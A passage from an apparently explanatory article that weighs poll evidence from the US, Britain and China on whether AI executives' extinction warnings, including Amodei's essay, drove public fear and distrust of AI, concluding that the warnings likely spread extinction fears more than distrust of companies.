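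Comparisons between countries do not show whether executives' warnings made the public afraid of AI either. Axios called the fear of AI largely an American phenomenon and cited a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. That difference would fit the critics' view, since most of the executives who warn of catastrophe are American. But the British are about as frightened as the Americans, and China differs from both countries in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a few executives' essays.

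The critics' best evidence comes from Britain, where YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern after a week of warnings about AI's risks in September 2026. But people were hearing about the attack on Hugging Face at the time as well as Amodei's essay, and Jacob Coxon, whose warning spread furthest, had left the industry.

Amodei's explanation, that people have long distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry, accounts for some of the public's distrust. It fits a 2023 poll that found low trust in technology executives. But it does not explain why trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose slightly in Gallup's surveys until 2025 and then slipped, since decades-old distrust should not change direction in a year. It also does not explain why people rate AI scientists so much lower than other scientists, or why they trust a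 medical algorithm less than a new drug, so some of the distrust is about AI itself.

The polls therefore support Amodei's careful claim that warnings are not the primary cause of the hostility, but they do not rule out that the warnings contributed. Few people would have worked out for themselves how AI could cause human extinction, although participants in the Engagious groups drew heavily on films such as The Terminator. The executives' warnings have probably done more to spread the fear of extinction than to increase distrust of the companies or opposition to data centres, which are what people are organising against.
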